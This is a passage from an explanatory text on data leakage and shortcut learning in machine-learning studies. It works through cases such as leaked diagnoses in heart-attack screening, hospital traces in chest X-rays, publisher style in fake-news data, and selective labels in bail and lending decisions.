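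Kapoor and Narayanan found reviews from 17 fields that had identified leakage in 294 papers. By May 2024, their running list, Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, had grown to 648 papers in 30 fields. Illegitimate inputs appear in 7 of its 41 entries. They regard their count as a lower bound, since most reviewers read the papers without checking the code. The count also can't show what share of all papers has leakage, because the papers weren't a random sample.

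The count also doesn't show how much each error mattered. In *Which Leakage Types Matter?*, Roth (2026) measured the effects of several types of leakage on 2,047 datasets, though not the effect of inputs recorded after the outcome. Using the test records to rescale the inputs had almost no effect on the AUC. Choosing the best of ten model configurations by their test scores raised it by 0.040 on average.

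### Heart attacks in a health survey

Published models that use an American telephone survey to screen for heart attacks often report an AUC of about 0.89. Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues (2026), in *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening*, investigated how much of that AUC depends on leaky inputs. They used 2022 survey answers from 442,067 people, of whom 25,108 (5.68%) reported a past heart attack diagnosis.

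The team trained ten types of model: two versions of logistic regression, a random forest, three kinds of boosted trees, an EBM, a neural network and two pretrained networks for tabular data. Before training, they defined nested sets of inputs. The full set includes whether the person has had a chest CT scan, and whether they have an earlier diagnosis of angina (chest pain caused by poor blood supply to the heart) or coronary heart disease. The next set leaves out the scan and the diagnosis. The team trained each model on five random splits of the data, and the table gives the lowest and highest average scores among the ten.

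| Inputs | Number of inputs | AUC | Area under the precision–recall curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 39 | 0.8905–0.8933 | 0.412–0.429 |
| Without the heart-disease diagnosis and chest scan | 37 | 0.8395–0.8440 | 0.255–0.266 |
| Also without prior stroke | 36 | 0.8309–0.8362 | 0.233–0.243 |
| Only answers that need no clinician | 15 | 0.8178–0.8225 | 0.210–0.219 |

Removing the diagnosis and the scan lowered every model's AUC by 0.049 to 0.051, or about 6%. The area under the precision–recall curve fell by 37% to 39%. Precision is the share of flagged people who are real cases, and recall is the share of real cases that the model flags. The area under the precision–recall curve averages precision over all levels of recall. A random ranking would score about 0.057 here, which is the share of cases in the data.

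The two measures can differ this much because heart attacks are rare in the survey. Suppose that 57 of 1,000 people are cases, and that a model ranks 57 healthy people above all the cases and the other 886 healthy people below them. Its AUC is still 0.94, because each case outranks 886 of the 943 healthy people. But at most half of the people a clinic flags from the top of the list are cases, however many it flags. A leaked diagnosis that moves real cases to the top can therefore raise precision a lot while raising the AUC only a little.

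Bin Tareaf and colleagues attribute the whole loss to leakage, which is probably too strong. Doctors may discover heart disease while treating a heart attack, but they may also diagnose angina years before one. When a person reports both in a single interview, we can't tell which came first. A model meant to predict future heart attacks could legitimately use an existing angina diagnosis. The team also removed the diagnosis and the scan together, so the loss can't be divided between them. Some leakage may also remain in the smaller sets. The team mentions the time since the last check-up, which may be short because a heart attack brought the person under medical care.

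### Comparing model types on leaky data

Removing those two inputs changed the AUC about eleven times as much as switching from the worst of the ten models to the best. The models' scores were within 0.0028 of each other before the removal and within 0.0045 after it, although the paper describes them as collapsing into a narrow band after the removal. The leak raised all the scores by about the same amount, probably because even logistic regression can make full use of a strong yes-or-no input. Agreement between ten model types at 0.89 was therefore no evidence that the score was sound. A developer who had introduced a new type of model along with the leaky inputs might have credited the model with the extra 0.05.

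The EBM scored 0.8430 on the 37 inputs, against 0.8440 for the best model, so using a model with readable curves lost almost no accuracy. Ben Ammar and Karamti also found that different families of models scored within 0.04 of one another once the autism questionnaire was removed.

Leakage can also favour one type of model. Kapoor and Narayanan re-examined 12 papers on predicting civil wars. They found leakage in four, the same four that had reported that complex models did better than logistic regression. After correction, the complex models did no better in three of these, and in the fourth their lead in AUC shrank from 0.14 to 0.01. Most of the leaks came from how researchers had filled in missing values, and only one paper used stand-ins for the outcome as inputs.

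Some leaks help only flexible models. When Roth put copies of test records into the training data, the AUC of decision trees rose by up to 0.064 more than that of logistic regression. An unrestricted tree can memorise single records, whereas logistic regression has only one weight per input. A large performance gap between a flexible and a simple model is therefore a reason to look for duplicates and similar errors, but a small gap does not rule out target leakage.

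### What leakage looks like in a glass-box model

A leaked input can appear in an additive model as a term much larger than the others. In the logistic regression that Ramadan and colleagues trained, a code for cardiac arrest multiplied the odds of death by 220 (a log-odds score of 5.4), and a code for palliative care multiplied them by 98 (a score of 4.6). By comparison, a temperature above 41.5 °C scored about 1.0 in the 2015 pneumonia model.

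With a numerical input, the flaw may appear as an implausibly steep step in the model's curve. *Why do probabilistic clinical models fail to transport between sites* describes datasets in which researchers collect mostly positive and mostly negative cases from separate sources, then number the patients one source at a time. Suppose that 90% of patients 1 to 5,000 have the disease and 10% of patients 5,001 to 10,000 do. An EBM's curve for the patient number would be flat except for a drop of 4.4 in log-odds at patient 5,001, which no medical fact could explain.

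A very large term does not prove leakage. In the same logistic regression, a brief loss of vision multiplied the odds of death by 96 and an acute sinus infection by 37. Ramadan and colleagues attribute such results to rare diagnoses that were more common among the patients who died in this dataset. To distinguish leakage from this effect, you have to find out when and why staff entered the code.

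Smaller leaks are easy to miss because they usually push the prediction in the expected direction. The asthma score in the pneumonia model attracted attention because its sign was wrong. But any doctor would expect an angina diagnosis to raise the predicted chance of a heart attack, and antibiotics to raise the predicted chance of sepsis, so a reviewer who checks only whether each curve makes medical sense will miss both leaks.

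Some leaks are also too indirect to recognise. The code for a superficial injury to the cornea was the 17th most important input in the boosted-tree model of hospital deaths. Ramadan and colleagues suggest that clinicians document minor problems when a patient is fairly stable, so the code may indicate a low risk of death.

A leak can also be spread over many terms. The toddler questionnaire has ten items that count equally towards the score, so an additive model would probably give them similar weights. None would stand out, although together they determine the label. If 20 leaked codes each add 0.25 to the log odds, together they can add 5.0, almost as much as the code for cardiac arrest. This is a particular danger with text, where a model may have thousands of words or phrases as inputs.

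### Traces of the verdict in tribunal judgments

Researchers trying to predict court decisions rarely have the documents that the parties filed beforehand, so they usually use the published judgment, whose author already knew the outcome. *Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction* (Watson, Ribeiro de Faria and colleagues, 2026) measured the consequences using 33,158 claims from 13,253 judgments of the UK Employment Tribunal. The models predicted whether the worker won, lost or received some other result, such as an order for more evidence.

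The inputs were a few words describing the claim and a summary of the facts averaging about 80 words. A language model wrote both from the judgment and was instructed to leave the outcome out of the summary. A language model also supplied the labels for 32,030 training claims, while a human expert determined the outcomes of the 1,128 test claims from the full judgments.

Two law PhD students then read the test inputs and marked any that revealed the outcome. The 289 claims that at least one student marked, about a quarter of the total, formed the leaky subset, and the rest formed the clean one. All but one of the trained models did substantially better on the leaky subset. The exception, which used single words, scored 0.01 lower there. Watson and colleagues explain that a verdict usually shows in a phrase, such as "was unfairly dismissed", which the model could not recognise from separate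 words. The gap alone does not prove that the models used leaked phrases, since claims with an obvious outcome may be easier to predict for other reasons.

The team therefore examined their best interpretable model, a linear classifier with 5,000 three-word phrases as inputs. They had a language model pick out the phrases that seemed to reveal the result, and it chose 200. These phrases were more likely than the others to have very large weights. For example, "claimant failed to" counted strongly towards a loss.

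The team then removed phrases and measured macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the three outcomes. F1 combines precision and recall into one score, and a perfect score is 100.

| Phrases in training | Phrases in testing | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| All 5,000 | All 5,000 | 62.27 |
| All 5,000 | All except the 200 | 60.85 |
| All except the 200 | All except the 200 | 61.62 |
| Only the 200 | Only the 200 | 56.07 |

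The 200 phrases were enough to beat the two PhD students, who scored about 51 on the same texts. Yet the model lost only 0.65 points when it was trained without the phrases. With 1,128 test claims, an accuracy near 62% has a standard error of about 1.4 points. Comparing models on the same claims reduces that error, but a difference of 0.65 points could still be due to chance.

Watson and colleagues conclude that models can find genuine legal signals once the leaked phrases are removed, but the retrained model may have relied on other hints of the verdict among the remaining 4,800 phrases. The list of 200 is also unreliable. When a law professor and a PhD candidate judged a sample of 30 phrases, they agreed on 73%, and the language model agreed with the professor on only 53%. One phrase on the list, "unauthorised deduction from", is part of the usual name for a claim over unpaid wages, which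 a lawyer would know before the hearing. Part of the score of 56.07 may therefore come from legitimate information about the type of claim.

Documents written before the decision would allow a better test. Watson and colleagues cite a 2021 study of the European Court of Human Rights by Medvedeva and colleagues, in which models performed worse when they used such documents instead of summaries of judgments. The drop may overstate the leakage, because the earlier documents may lack facts that the court later relied on.

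## Traces of the site, the device and the recording session

The judges who wrote the tribunal judgments knew the verdict and left hints of it in the text. Data can also contain clues to the label when nobody who recorded them knew it. If a disease is common at one hospital and rare at another, and the two use different X-ray machines, a model can predict the disease by recognising the machine. The same can happen with any source that leaves a trace in its data, such as a scanner, a publisher or a laboratory session, if the label is more frequent in some sources than in others.

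### A model that knows only the hospital

In an invented example, hospitals A and B each supply 1,000 chest X-rays. Pneumonia is present in 340 of the X-rays from A and 10 of those from B. A model learns only to identify the hospital from the lettering in the corner of the X-ray, and it gives every X-ray from A a higher risk of pneumonia than every X-ray from B.

The AUC compares each of the 350 films with pneumonia to each of the 1,650 without it. A correct ranking counts as one point and a tie as half a point.

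| Film with pneumonia | Film without pneumonia | Pairs | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| From A | From B | 336,600 | 336,600 |
| From A | From A | 224,400 | 112,200 |
| From B | From B | 9,900 | 4,950 |
| From B | From A | 6,600 | 0 |
| All | All | 577,500 | 453,750 |

The model's AUC on the pooled films is 453,750/577,500, or 0.79. Within either hospital, every pair is tied, so its AUC is 0.50.

If a share $a$ of the positive cases and a share $b$ of the negative cases come from the source with the higher rate, a model that knows only the source scores

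$$\text{AUC}=\tfrac12\,(1+a-b).$$

Here $a$ is 340/350 and $b$ is 660/1,650. The score reaches 1.0 when all the positive cases come from one source and all the negative cases from the other.

Knowing the hospital does help predict pneumonia, since patients at A are more likely to have it. But a doctor at A already knows the hospital and needs to know which patients there are ill. The pooled AUC mostly doesn't measure this, because 58% of its pairs compare an ill patient at A with a healthy patient at B.

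### Pneumonia at three hospital systems

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, studied the problem with 158,323 real films. They trained a convolutional neural network, a type designed for images, on films from Mount Sinai Hospital and the National Institutes of Health Clinical Center (NIH). At Mount Sinai, 34.2% of films had a pneumonia label, compared with 1.2% at the NIH. They set aside 3,807 films from Indiana, 1.0% of them with pneumonia, for external validation.

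The difference in rates had at least two causes. Most Mount Sinai films came from portable machines, which staff use for patients too unstable to travel to the radiology department. The software that labeled Mount Sinai's films from written reports also used a looser standard, counting a film as positive if the radiologist mentioned pneumonia as a possibility.

The table gives the AUC for each combination of training and test films.

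| Trained on | Tested on NIH | Tested on Mount Sinai | Tested on both, pooled | Tested on Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The network trained on both hospitals had an AUC of 0.931 on their pooled test films, but it was no better within either hospital than a network trained there alone. A model that ranked films only by hospital had an AUC of 0.861 on the same set. By the paper's figures, about three quarters of the pairs in that set consist of a Mount Sinai film with pneumonia and an NIH film without it. To reach 0.931, the network must have ranked about 98% or more of those pairs correctly.

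The network's score of 0.815 in Indiana is slightly higher than its score within either of its own hospitals. The pooled score of 0.931 was therefore too high to begin with, and the fall from it doesn't show that the network performs worse at a new hospital. The Indiana result is imprecise, with a confidence interval from 0.745 to 0.885, because only 39 of the films there showed pneumonia.

In a second experiment, Zech and colleagues tested whether unequal pneumonia rates between hospitals also make a network worse at reading films. They drew five samples of 10,000 patients from each hospital and kept the overall pneumonia rate at 5%, but varied how the cases were divided between the hospitals. The last column gives the score, calculated with the formula above, for a model that predicts pneumonia from the hospital alone.

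| Rate at Mount Sinai | Rate at NIH | AUC, pooled test | AUC, Indiana | Hospital alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 | 0.76 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 | 0.71 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 | 0.50 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 | 0.71 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 | 0.76 |

As the difference between the hospitals' pneumonia rates grew, the pooled score rose and the Indiana score fell. This suggests that the networks learned less about pneumonia when the hospital was a better predictor of it. The evidence for the fall is weaker than the evidence for the rise, because the confidence intervals for the Indiana scores overlap.

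A network trained to identify the hospital was correct for 99.95% of the NIH films and 99.98% of the Mount Sinai films. Using data from a single hospital would not necessarily remove such traces, because another network separated Mount Sinai's inpatient and emergency department portable films without error. The two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and the emergency department's system stored its films with light and dark inverted. Pneumonia rates also differed, at 41.1% on the inpatient wards and 32.8% in the emergency department. Zech and colleagues noticed the difference in equipment only when they looked through the images afterwards.

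### COVID-19 films from separate sources

In the pneumonia data, both hospitals had positive and negative films. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, many developers used datasets in which all the positive films came from one source and all the negative films from another. This makes $a$ equal to 1 and $b$ equal to 0 in the formula, so a model could get a perfect score without learning anything about the disease.

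In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) rebuilt a dataset of this kind. Its positive films were 408 images that a public collection had gathered from scientific articles and websites, and its negative films came from the NIH collection. A network trained on this dataset did very well on held-out films but lost half of its predictive performance on films from Valencia in Spain.

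Simpler models had the same problem, so the network's size did not explain the drop. The drop also remained when the team counted a Spanish film as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19. They checked this because the Spanish labels came from laboratory tests, which can be positive when the lungs look normal, whereas the images from scientific articles might have shown unusually clear signs of disease. In Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, a report on the 2021 journal version, Janizek says that changing the network's design had limited impact and changing the data had a sizable one.

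The team looked for the trace with heat maps and image editing, then tested some suspected features by hand. One was the laterality marker, a small label that shows which side of the body is which. Swapping the markers of a positive and a negative film lowered the predicted log odds of COVID-19 by 5.63 for the positive film and raised them by 13.85 for the negative one, multiplying the negative film's odds by about a million. For comparison, the team swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. Only about four raised the negative film's score by more than the marker swap did, and none lowered the positive film's score by more.

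The patient's position was another trace. Shoulders tended to appear at the upper edge of the positive films and slightly lower in the negative ones. Moving the shoulders of a negative film to the top corners raised its log odds by 6.57. These edits show that the network can react strongly to a marker or a posture, but they cover very few films and do not measure how much each trace contributed to the overall score.

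A dataset from a single region did not solve the problem. DeGrave and colleagues trained a second network on the Valencia films, both positive and negative, which one research team had published. This network also did well on its own held-out films and badly on the first dataset. The negative films came from one hospital and the positive ones from several, and the positive and negative collections covered different periods.

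Some traces may also carry over to a new hospital. The difference in shoulder position was present in both datasets, and networks could recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam in both. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that only a minority of the performance came from signs of COVID-19. They found that half of the performance disappeared on outside films, but they did not measure how much of the remaining half came from shared traces, so their conclusion is plausible but not established.

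When an image's source perfectly predicts its label, it is impossible to tell from the dataset alone whether a model has learned to recognise the source or the disease. A method that prevents the network from recognising the source would also prevent it from recognising the disease. DeGrave and Janizek therefore advise that every hospital in a study supply both positive and negative films.

### Why covering a visible mark often fails

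If a network uses a metal marker in the corner of a film, cropping the corner or painting over it removes that trace, but the rest of the image usually contains others.

Zech and colleagues divided each film into 49 regions and examined which ones indicated the hospital it came from. In 100 NIH films, an average of 35.7 regions per film each indicated the NIH with at least 95% certainty, and every film had at least 21 such regions. The markers had a particularly strong influence, but the team concludes that the network did not need them to identify the hospital. The region counts are weaker evidence for this than they appear, because a deep network's value for one region also depends on the pixels around it, so a marker may have influenced several regions. Covering the markers and testing the network again would have been more direct.

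Some traces are spread across the whole image. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* tests whether a single image property can separate films with COVID-19 from films without it, using a separate detector for each property. In COVIDx, a public dataset assembled by computer scientists, sharpness and contrast each did so. Cropping the films to the lungs would not remove these traces, because the crop has the same sharpness and contrast as the full film. The detectors found neither trace in three datasets curated by medical professionals, though those datasets could contain other traces.

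Masking a marker can also leave a trace. If only hospital A prints a marker in the left corner, and a developer paints a black box over every marker, the box identifies hospital A just as well. Painting the box on every film from both hospitals avoids this, but differences in contrast, compression and posture remain.

After masking, a developer can train a second network to predict the source from the edited films. If it succeeds, the films still contain traces of their source. This doesn't prove that the disease model uses those traces, but it leaves a high score on a held-out test open to doubt.

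### Laboratories and recording sessions

Pathologists diagnose cancer from thin slices of stained tissue. Laboratories differ in how they cut, stain and scan the slices, so a digital slide carries a trace of the medical centre that made it. Many current tools build on pathology foundation models, large networks that turn a slide image into a list of numbers that other developers use as inputs. In a 2025 preprint, *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen tested ten such models. All ten strongly encoded the medical centre. Biological features, such as the type of cancer, outweighed the centre in only one model, and only slightly.

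A diagnostic model built on these numbers can use the centre as a shortcut only if the diagnosis is more common at some centres than at others. But a developer who reuses a foundation model may never look at the original slides, and so may not notice that the numbers identify the laboratory.

A recording can also carry traces of when it was made. Electroencephalography (EEG) measures voltages on the scalp, which drift slowly as the electrodes settle and the person gets tired. Some researchers trained models to tell from EEG what kind of picture a person was looking at. They showed the pictures in blocks, for example all the dogs in a row, then all the pianos. If they then split the recordings at random, every test recording was made close in time to training recordings with the same label. A model could then name every class correctly from the time of recording alone.

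Ren Li and colleagues examined such experiments in *The Perils and Pitfalls of Block Design for EEG Classification Experiments*. They showed the pictures in random order, so that the time of a recording no longer revealed the class. The models' accuracy then fell to about chance. Masking would be hard here, because the drift is part of the same signal as any response to the picture.

Models that try to identify which app produced encrypted internet traffic face a similar problem. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026) explain in *Bias in the Shadows* that an internet address may predict the app as long as addresses stay fixed in the network where researchers captured the traffic, but it becomes unreliable where addresses change.

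### A fake-news test that measures the publisher

A publisher's house style can be a trace too. Verma (2026), in *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?*, investigated why models that classify articles in a popular collection of "fake and real news" often score about 99%. The collection has 21,417 real articles, all from the news agency Reuters, and 23,481 fake ones from websites that fact-checkers had flagged. As in the COVID-19 data, the source and the label match perfectly.

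Three flaws were easy to identify. The collection's topic field uses two values for real articles and six others for fake ones, so the field alone reveals the label. The word "Reuters" appears in 99.2% of the real articles and 0.04% of the fake ones. The collection also contains so many duplicates that, after an ordinary random split, 19.4% of the test articles had an exact copy in the training set.

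Verma used logistic regression on words and two-word phrases to measure the effect of each step. The scores are F1 for fake articles, and a perfect score is 1.

| What the model could use | F1 |
|---|---|
| The topic field, without the article | 1.000 |
| The article, without the topic field | 0.994 |
| The same, after removing "Reuters" and duplicates | 0.981 |
| The same, without the 100 most influential words | 0.960 |
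| The same, without the 1,000 most influential words | 0.926 |

Deleting words, like masking a marker, fails because the model can use other clues instead. Strong clues that an article was real included "said" and the names of weekdays, which are typical of agency reports. Clues that an article was fake included "video" and "featured image", which are typical of websites. Such habits appear throughout the text. The model needed only 543 training articles to reach 0.933.

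To remove the publisher's influence, Verma tested the models on 1,267 short political statements from LIAR, a separate dataset rated by fact-checkers. Three models trained on the news articles had AUCs between 0.54 and 0.57, and none was as accurate as calling every statement true. One was DistilBERT, a language model that takes word order and context into account.

The result fits the idea that the models had learned to recognise publishers. But the statements in this test average 18 words, compared with 415 for the articles, so the test changes the length as well as the source, as Verma acknowledges. The comparison also includes no model trained on LIAR itself, so we can't tell how well any model could judge these statements from their wording alone.

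Within the news collection, Verma also trained models on older articles and tested them on newer ones. Scores hardly changed because the publishers kept their style, so the test shared the flaw, even though developers often regard a split by date as realistic. A split by topic was harder, and the average precision (a summary of the precision–recall curve) of the best simple model fell from 0.9995 to 0.948, while DistilBERT's fell from 1.000 to 0.861 on average over five runs.

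DistilBERT had been the better model on the random split, so it seems to have used its extra capacity to recognise the sources. Its F1 on validation articles from the training topics was 0.9999, so the problem could not be seen there. On the new topics its F1 was 0.26, because it called almost every article fake. A better cut-off between real and fake would have raised this to about 0.80, so much of the drop came from the choice of cut-off.

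### Surgical tools in the picture

Zech and colleagues mention chest tubes, a trace that external validation may miss because it appears in images from most hospitals. Doctors treat a collapsed lung with a chest tube, so X-rays of collapsed lungs often show one. A model that relies on the tube could score well at many hospitals but would miss collapsed lungs in newly arrived patients who have no tube yet.

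Surgical videos contain a similar trace. In *Analysis and mitigation of equipment-induced shortcuts in AI models for laparoscopic cholecystectomy*, Protserov, Repalo and colleagues (2026) studied a model that guides surgeons during gallbladder removal through small incisions by marking where cutting is safe or dangerous in the camera image. Its data came from 289 videos at 136 institutions in 37 countries, but surgeons everywhere put their instruments and point their light where it is safe to cut. A model can therefore predict the safe zone from the instrument's position. If an inexperienced surgeon moves the instrument to a dangerous place, the predicted safe zone may move with it.

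Accuracy on the test videos can't reveal this, so the team checked whether predictions stayed the same when only the instruments moved. They selected 23 short clips with a nearly still background and, from each clip, 50 pairs of frames between which the instruments had moved far. They compared the two predictions in each pair using the Dice score, which is twice the area that two zones share, divided by the sum of their areas. If two predicted zones of 100 pixels each share 87 pixels, the score is 0.87. A model that ignored the instruments would score close to 1.

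The average was 0.873, and the worst clip scored 0.668. Some of the disagreement may have other causes, since the instruments hide different tissue in the two frames and the background is never completely still.

To weaken the link, the team pasted pictures of instruments at random positions into the training images.

| Pasted into each training image | Average consistency | Worst clip |
|---|---|---|
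| Nothing | 0.873 | 0.668 |
| Two black shapes in the outline of instruments | 0.879 | 0.652 |
| One real instrument | 0.893 | 0.698 |
| Two real instruments | 0.908 | 0.765 |
| Three real instruments | 0.897 | 0.780 |

The black shapes covered as much of the image as the real instruments but helped very little. The model apparently had to see realistic instruments in places where cutting was dangerous before it relied less on instruments.

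To test the effect of lighting, the team brightened a random spot inside the predicted safe zone. On average, 5% of the pixels that the model had marked as dangerous then changed to safe. After training with random lighting changes, the average fell to 1.5%.

These changes hardly affected how well the model's zones matched the experts' zones on the test videos, so a developer who looked only at that score would have seen no reason to make them. Protserov and colleagues expect the changes to help when less experienced surgeons operate, but they have not yet tested the model on such operations.

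## Who enters the data and who receives a label

Selection bias is a distortion that arises when entry into a dataset depends on things related to the inputs and the outcome. It comes from missing cases, so a developer can't look for it in the data as they could look for a surgical instrument or a hospital's marker in an image. A similar problem arises when a case enters the dataset but an earlier decision, such as refusing a loan, prevents anyone from learning the outcome.

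### Two unrelated diseases in one hospital

In a hypothetical population of 10,000 people, diseases A and B each affect 10%, and having one doesn't change the chance of having the other. A hospital admits everyone who has at least one of the diseases and nobody else.

| Group | With B | Without B | Share with B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone with A | 100 | 900 | 10% |
| Everyone without A | 900 | 8,100 | 10% |
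| Admitted, with A | 100 | 900 | 10% |
| Admitted, without A | 900 | 0 | 100% |

A patient without A must have B, or they wouldn't be in the hospital. A model trained on the 1,900 admissions to predict B therefore associates A with a lower risk of B, and one trained to predict A associates B with a lower risk of A. The model that predicts B from A has an AUC of 0.95 on held-out patients from the same hospital, but only 0.50 on all 10,000 people.

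Real hospitals also admit people for other reasons. If this one admitted 5% of the people with neither disease, its records would include 405 more patients. The share with B among patients without A would fall to 69%, still far above 10%.

The size of the distortion follows from Bayes' rule. With $S=1$ for entry into the dataset,

$$\operatorname{logit}P(Y{=}1\mid x,S{=}1)=\operatorname{logit}P(Y{=}1\mid x)+\ln\frac{P(S{=}1\mid Y{=}1,x)}{P(S{=}1\mid Y{=}0,x)},$$

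where logit means log odds. The last term compares how likely people with and without the outcome are to enter the data when their inputs are the same. If entry depends only on the recorded inputs, the term is zero and the predicted risk is right, though there may be few records for some inputs. If it depends only on the outcome, the term is a constant, so an additive model's curves keep their shape but every prediction is too high or too low. The curves themselves change when the term varies with $x$. In the example, people with A enter whether or not they have B, so their term is zero. People without A are 20 times as likely to enter if they have B, which adds 3.0 to their log odds.

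Epidemiologists call this collider bias because two influences meet, or collide, in determining who enters the sample. Griffith, Morris and colleagues (2020) point out in *Collider bias undermines our understanding of COVID-19 disease risk and severity* that it can even help a prediction model. A model trained on people who had a COVID-19 test in London should predict test results well in the north-east of England if the same sorts of people get tested there, but it will do worse at predicting who is infected in the whole population.

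### COVID-19 tests, inpatients and survivors

Griffith and colleagues explain the problem with a simplified version of British testing before late April 2020. In their version, only front-line health workers and people ill enough to need hospital care get a test. The tested health workers include many mild cases, whereas everyone else in the sample is severely ill, so health work seems to protect against severe COVID-19. This pattern appeared in early studies, according to *Causal inference methods for systematic reviews*.

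Many traits besides occupation were associated with who was tested for COVID-19. UK Biobank is a research project that holds health data on volunteers, and when Griffith and colleagues examined it, 1,410 of its 486,967 participants had data on COVID-19 tests. Of 2,556 recorded traits, 811 were associated with having had a test, including frailty, medication, air pollution and genetic ancestry. Any of these traits could therefore appear linked to infection among the tested participants without being linked to it in the whole group.

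The association between ACE inhibitors, a type of blood-pressure drug, and infection changed with the sample. Among users of a British symptom-tracking app, people who took the drugs were twice as likely to report a probable infection, even after adjustment for age, weight and some illnesses. An earlier, smaller version of the data had given an odds ratio above four. Among app users who had taken a test, the association vanished or slightly reversed. Researchers who analysed the app data found that selective participation could explain the link, although this doesn't prove that it did.

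Griffith and colleagues also calculated how easily selection could produce a false link between smoking and infection. They assumed that 27% of the population smokes but only 5% of the sample does, and varied the other influences on who entered the sample. In 40% of the combinations, smoking appeared to double or halve the odds of infection although it had no effect. The 40% isn't the probability that a published link is false, because the combinations included implausible ones as well as plausible ones.

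The 1980s pneumonia records contain only inpatients, and admission alone could make a chronic condition look protective. Suppose that 20% of people with pneumonia have a severe case, and that 30% of severe cases and 2% of mild cases die. Doctors admit every severe case, every mild case with a history of chest pain, and a quarter of the other mild cases. Among inpatients, 7.6% of those with the history die, compared with 16% of the others, although the history affects neither severity nor survival and all inpatients get the same care. This could account for part of the protective effects of chest pain and asthma that Lengerich and colleagues attribute to treatment. The distortion would disappear if the model's inputs measured severity completely. The pneumonia data include examination findings and laboratory results, which partly measure severity, so the model probably corrects for some of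 the distortion.

Surveys miss people who have died, so every respondent with a past heart attack in the study by Bin Tareaf and colleagues had survived it. Suppose a trait doubles the rate of heart attacks from 4% to 8% but halves the share of victims who survive from 80% to 40%. Then 3.4% of living people with the trait and 3.2% of those without it would report a heart attack, so the trait would look almost harmless. The team's 2022 models lost less than 0.002 in AUC on the 2023 survey, but this test could not reveal the problem because the 2023 survey also missed people who had died.

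Researchers can correct for selection by weighting each person by the inverse of their chance of entering the sample. To estimate that chance, they need data on people who did not enter. UK Biobank researchers have some of these data, but not on symptoms or on how readily people seek care. Weighting also requires that everyone has some chance of entry. In the hospital example with two diseases, no weights could help, because the records include none of the 8,100 people with neither disease.

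### Outcomes that nobody observes

A bank finds out whether an applicant repays only if it makes the loan. A pathologist can confirm a cancer only if a doctor takes a biopsy. Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues (2017) named this situation in *The Selective Labels Problem*. Their main example is bail, where a court learns whether a defendant would return for trial only if the judge releases that person. Who gets a label can also depend on money. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) notes that a judge may set bail that the defendant then has to pay to be released.

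Suppose 100 defendants have identical files. The judge sees that 50 of them have family in court, which nobody records. Of those 50, 10% would fail to return, compared with 40% of the others. The judge releases all 50 and 10 of the others. Nine of the 60 fail to return, so a model trained on the released defendants predicts a risk of 15%, and a test on held-out released defendants confirms it. If a court released all 100 because of that prediction, 25 would fail to return.

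The error depends on how well judges use what they see. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) found that 90% of the judges studied did worse than a bail algorithm when they overrode it. The defendants such judges release may be no safer than their files suggest.

Selective labels make it easier to evaluate a strict model than a lenient one. In *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, D'Amour (2025) gives an example from his work on small loans. He could look up whether an applicant repaid only if loan officers had approved the loan, so he could check the model's refusals of people the officers had approved, but not its approvals of people they had refused.

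The missing outcomes still leave a range of possible default rates. Suppose a model would approve 650 applicants. Officers approved 500 of those 650, and 40 of the 500 defaulted. Officers refused the other 150. The default rate among the applicants the model would approve is then 40/650, or 6%, if all 150 would have repaid, and 190/650, or 29%, if none would have. The data can't narrow this range without further assumptions.

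### Comparing lenient and strict decision-makers

Some judges release more defendants than others, so a lenient judge's cases show what happens to defendants whom a strict judge would have jailed. Lakkaraju and colleagues use this in a method called contraction. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of 100 defendants, while a strict judge releases 70 of another 100, and 12 of those 70 fail to return. A developer starts with the 90 defendants the lenient judge released, removes the 20 with the highest risk predicted by the model, and counts the failures among the remaining 70. If there are nine, selecting defendants with the model led to fewer failures than the strict judge's decisions at the same release rate, based only on observed outcomes.

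The comparison is fair only if the two judges receive similar defendants, as they would if cases were assigned at random. It also leaves out the 10 people whom even the lenient judge jailed. A model working alone might release some of them, so the nine failures measure the model's choices only among cases a judge has already screened.

*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) uses the near-random assignment of cases to judges. In its policy simulation, an algorithm could reduce crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or jail up to 41.9% fewer people without increasing crime. These figures are less certain than a contraction result because, if the algorithm jails different people but the same number, it must release some whom judges had jailed, and nobody has observed what those people would do if released.

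A randomised trial can measure errors more precisely. In a 2025 paper that D'Amour reviews, Ben-Michael and colleagues consider a trial that randomly assigns whether a human decision-maker sees a model's advice. The two groups should contain the same share of applicants who would repay. If officers who see the advice approve 30 more of these applicants, they must also refuse 30 fewer, so the trial gives the exact difference in both kinds of error. For a model that decides alone, the data still give only a range, though combining both groups makes it narrower than contraction does.

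An exact answer for a model on its own requires assumptions. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) obtains one if past decisions depended only on recorded data and every type of case had some chance of a label. The bail example violates the first condition because the judge looked for family in court. The second fails if all judges jail a certain type of defendant. This is one reason standard corrections can fail even when the records contain everything the judges knew, as De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova discuss in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018). They propose filling in some of the missing information from cases on which experts consistently agree, but this would also copy any mistake the experts share. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) uses differences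 between judges to estimate a model's error rate, and concludes that an exact answer requires overly strong assumptions.

### Police patrols and recorded crime

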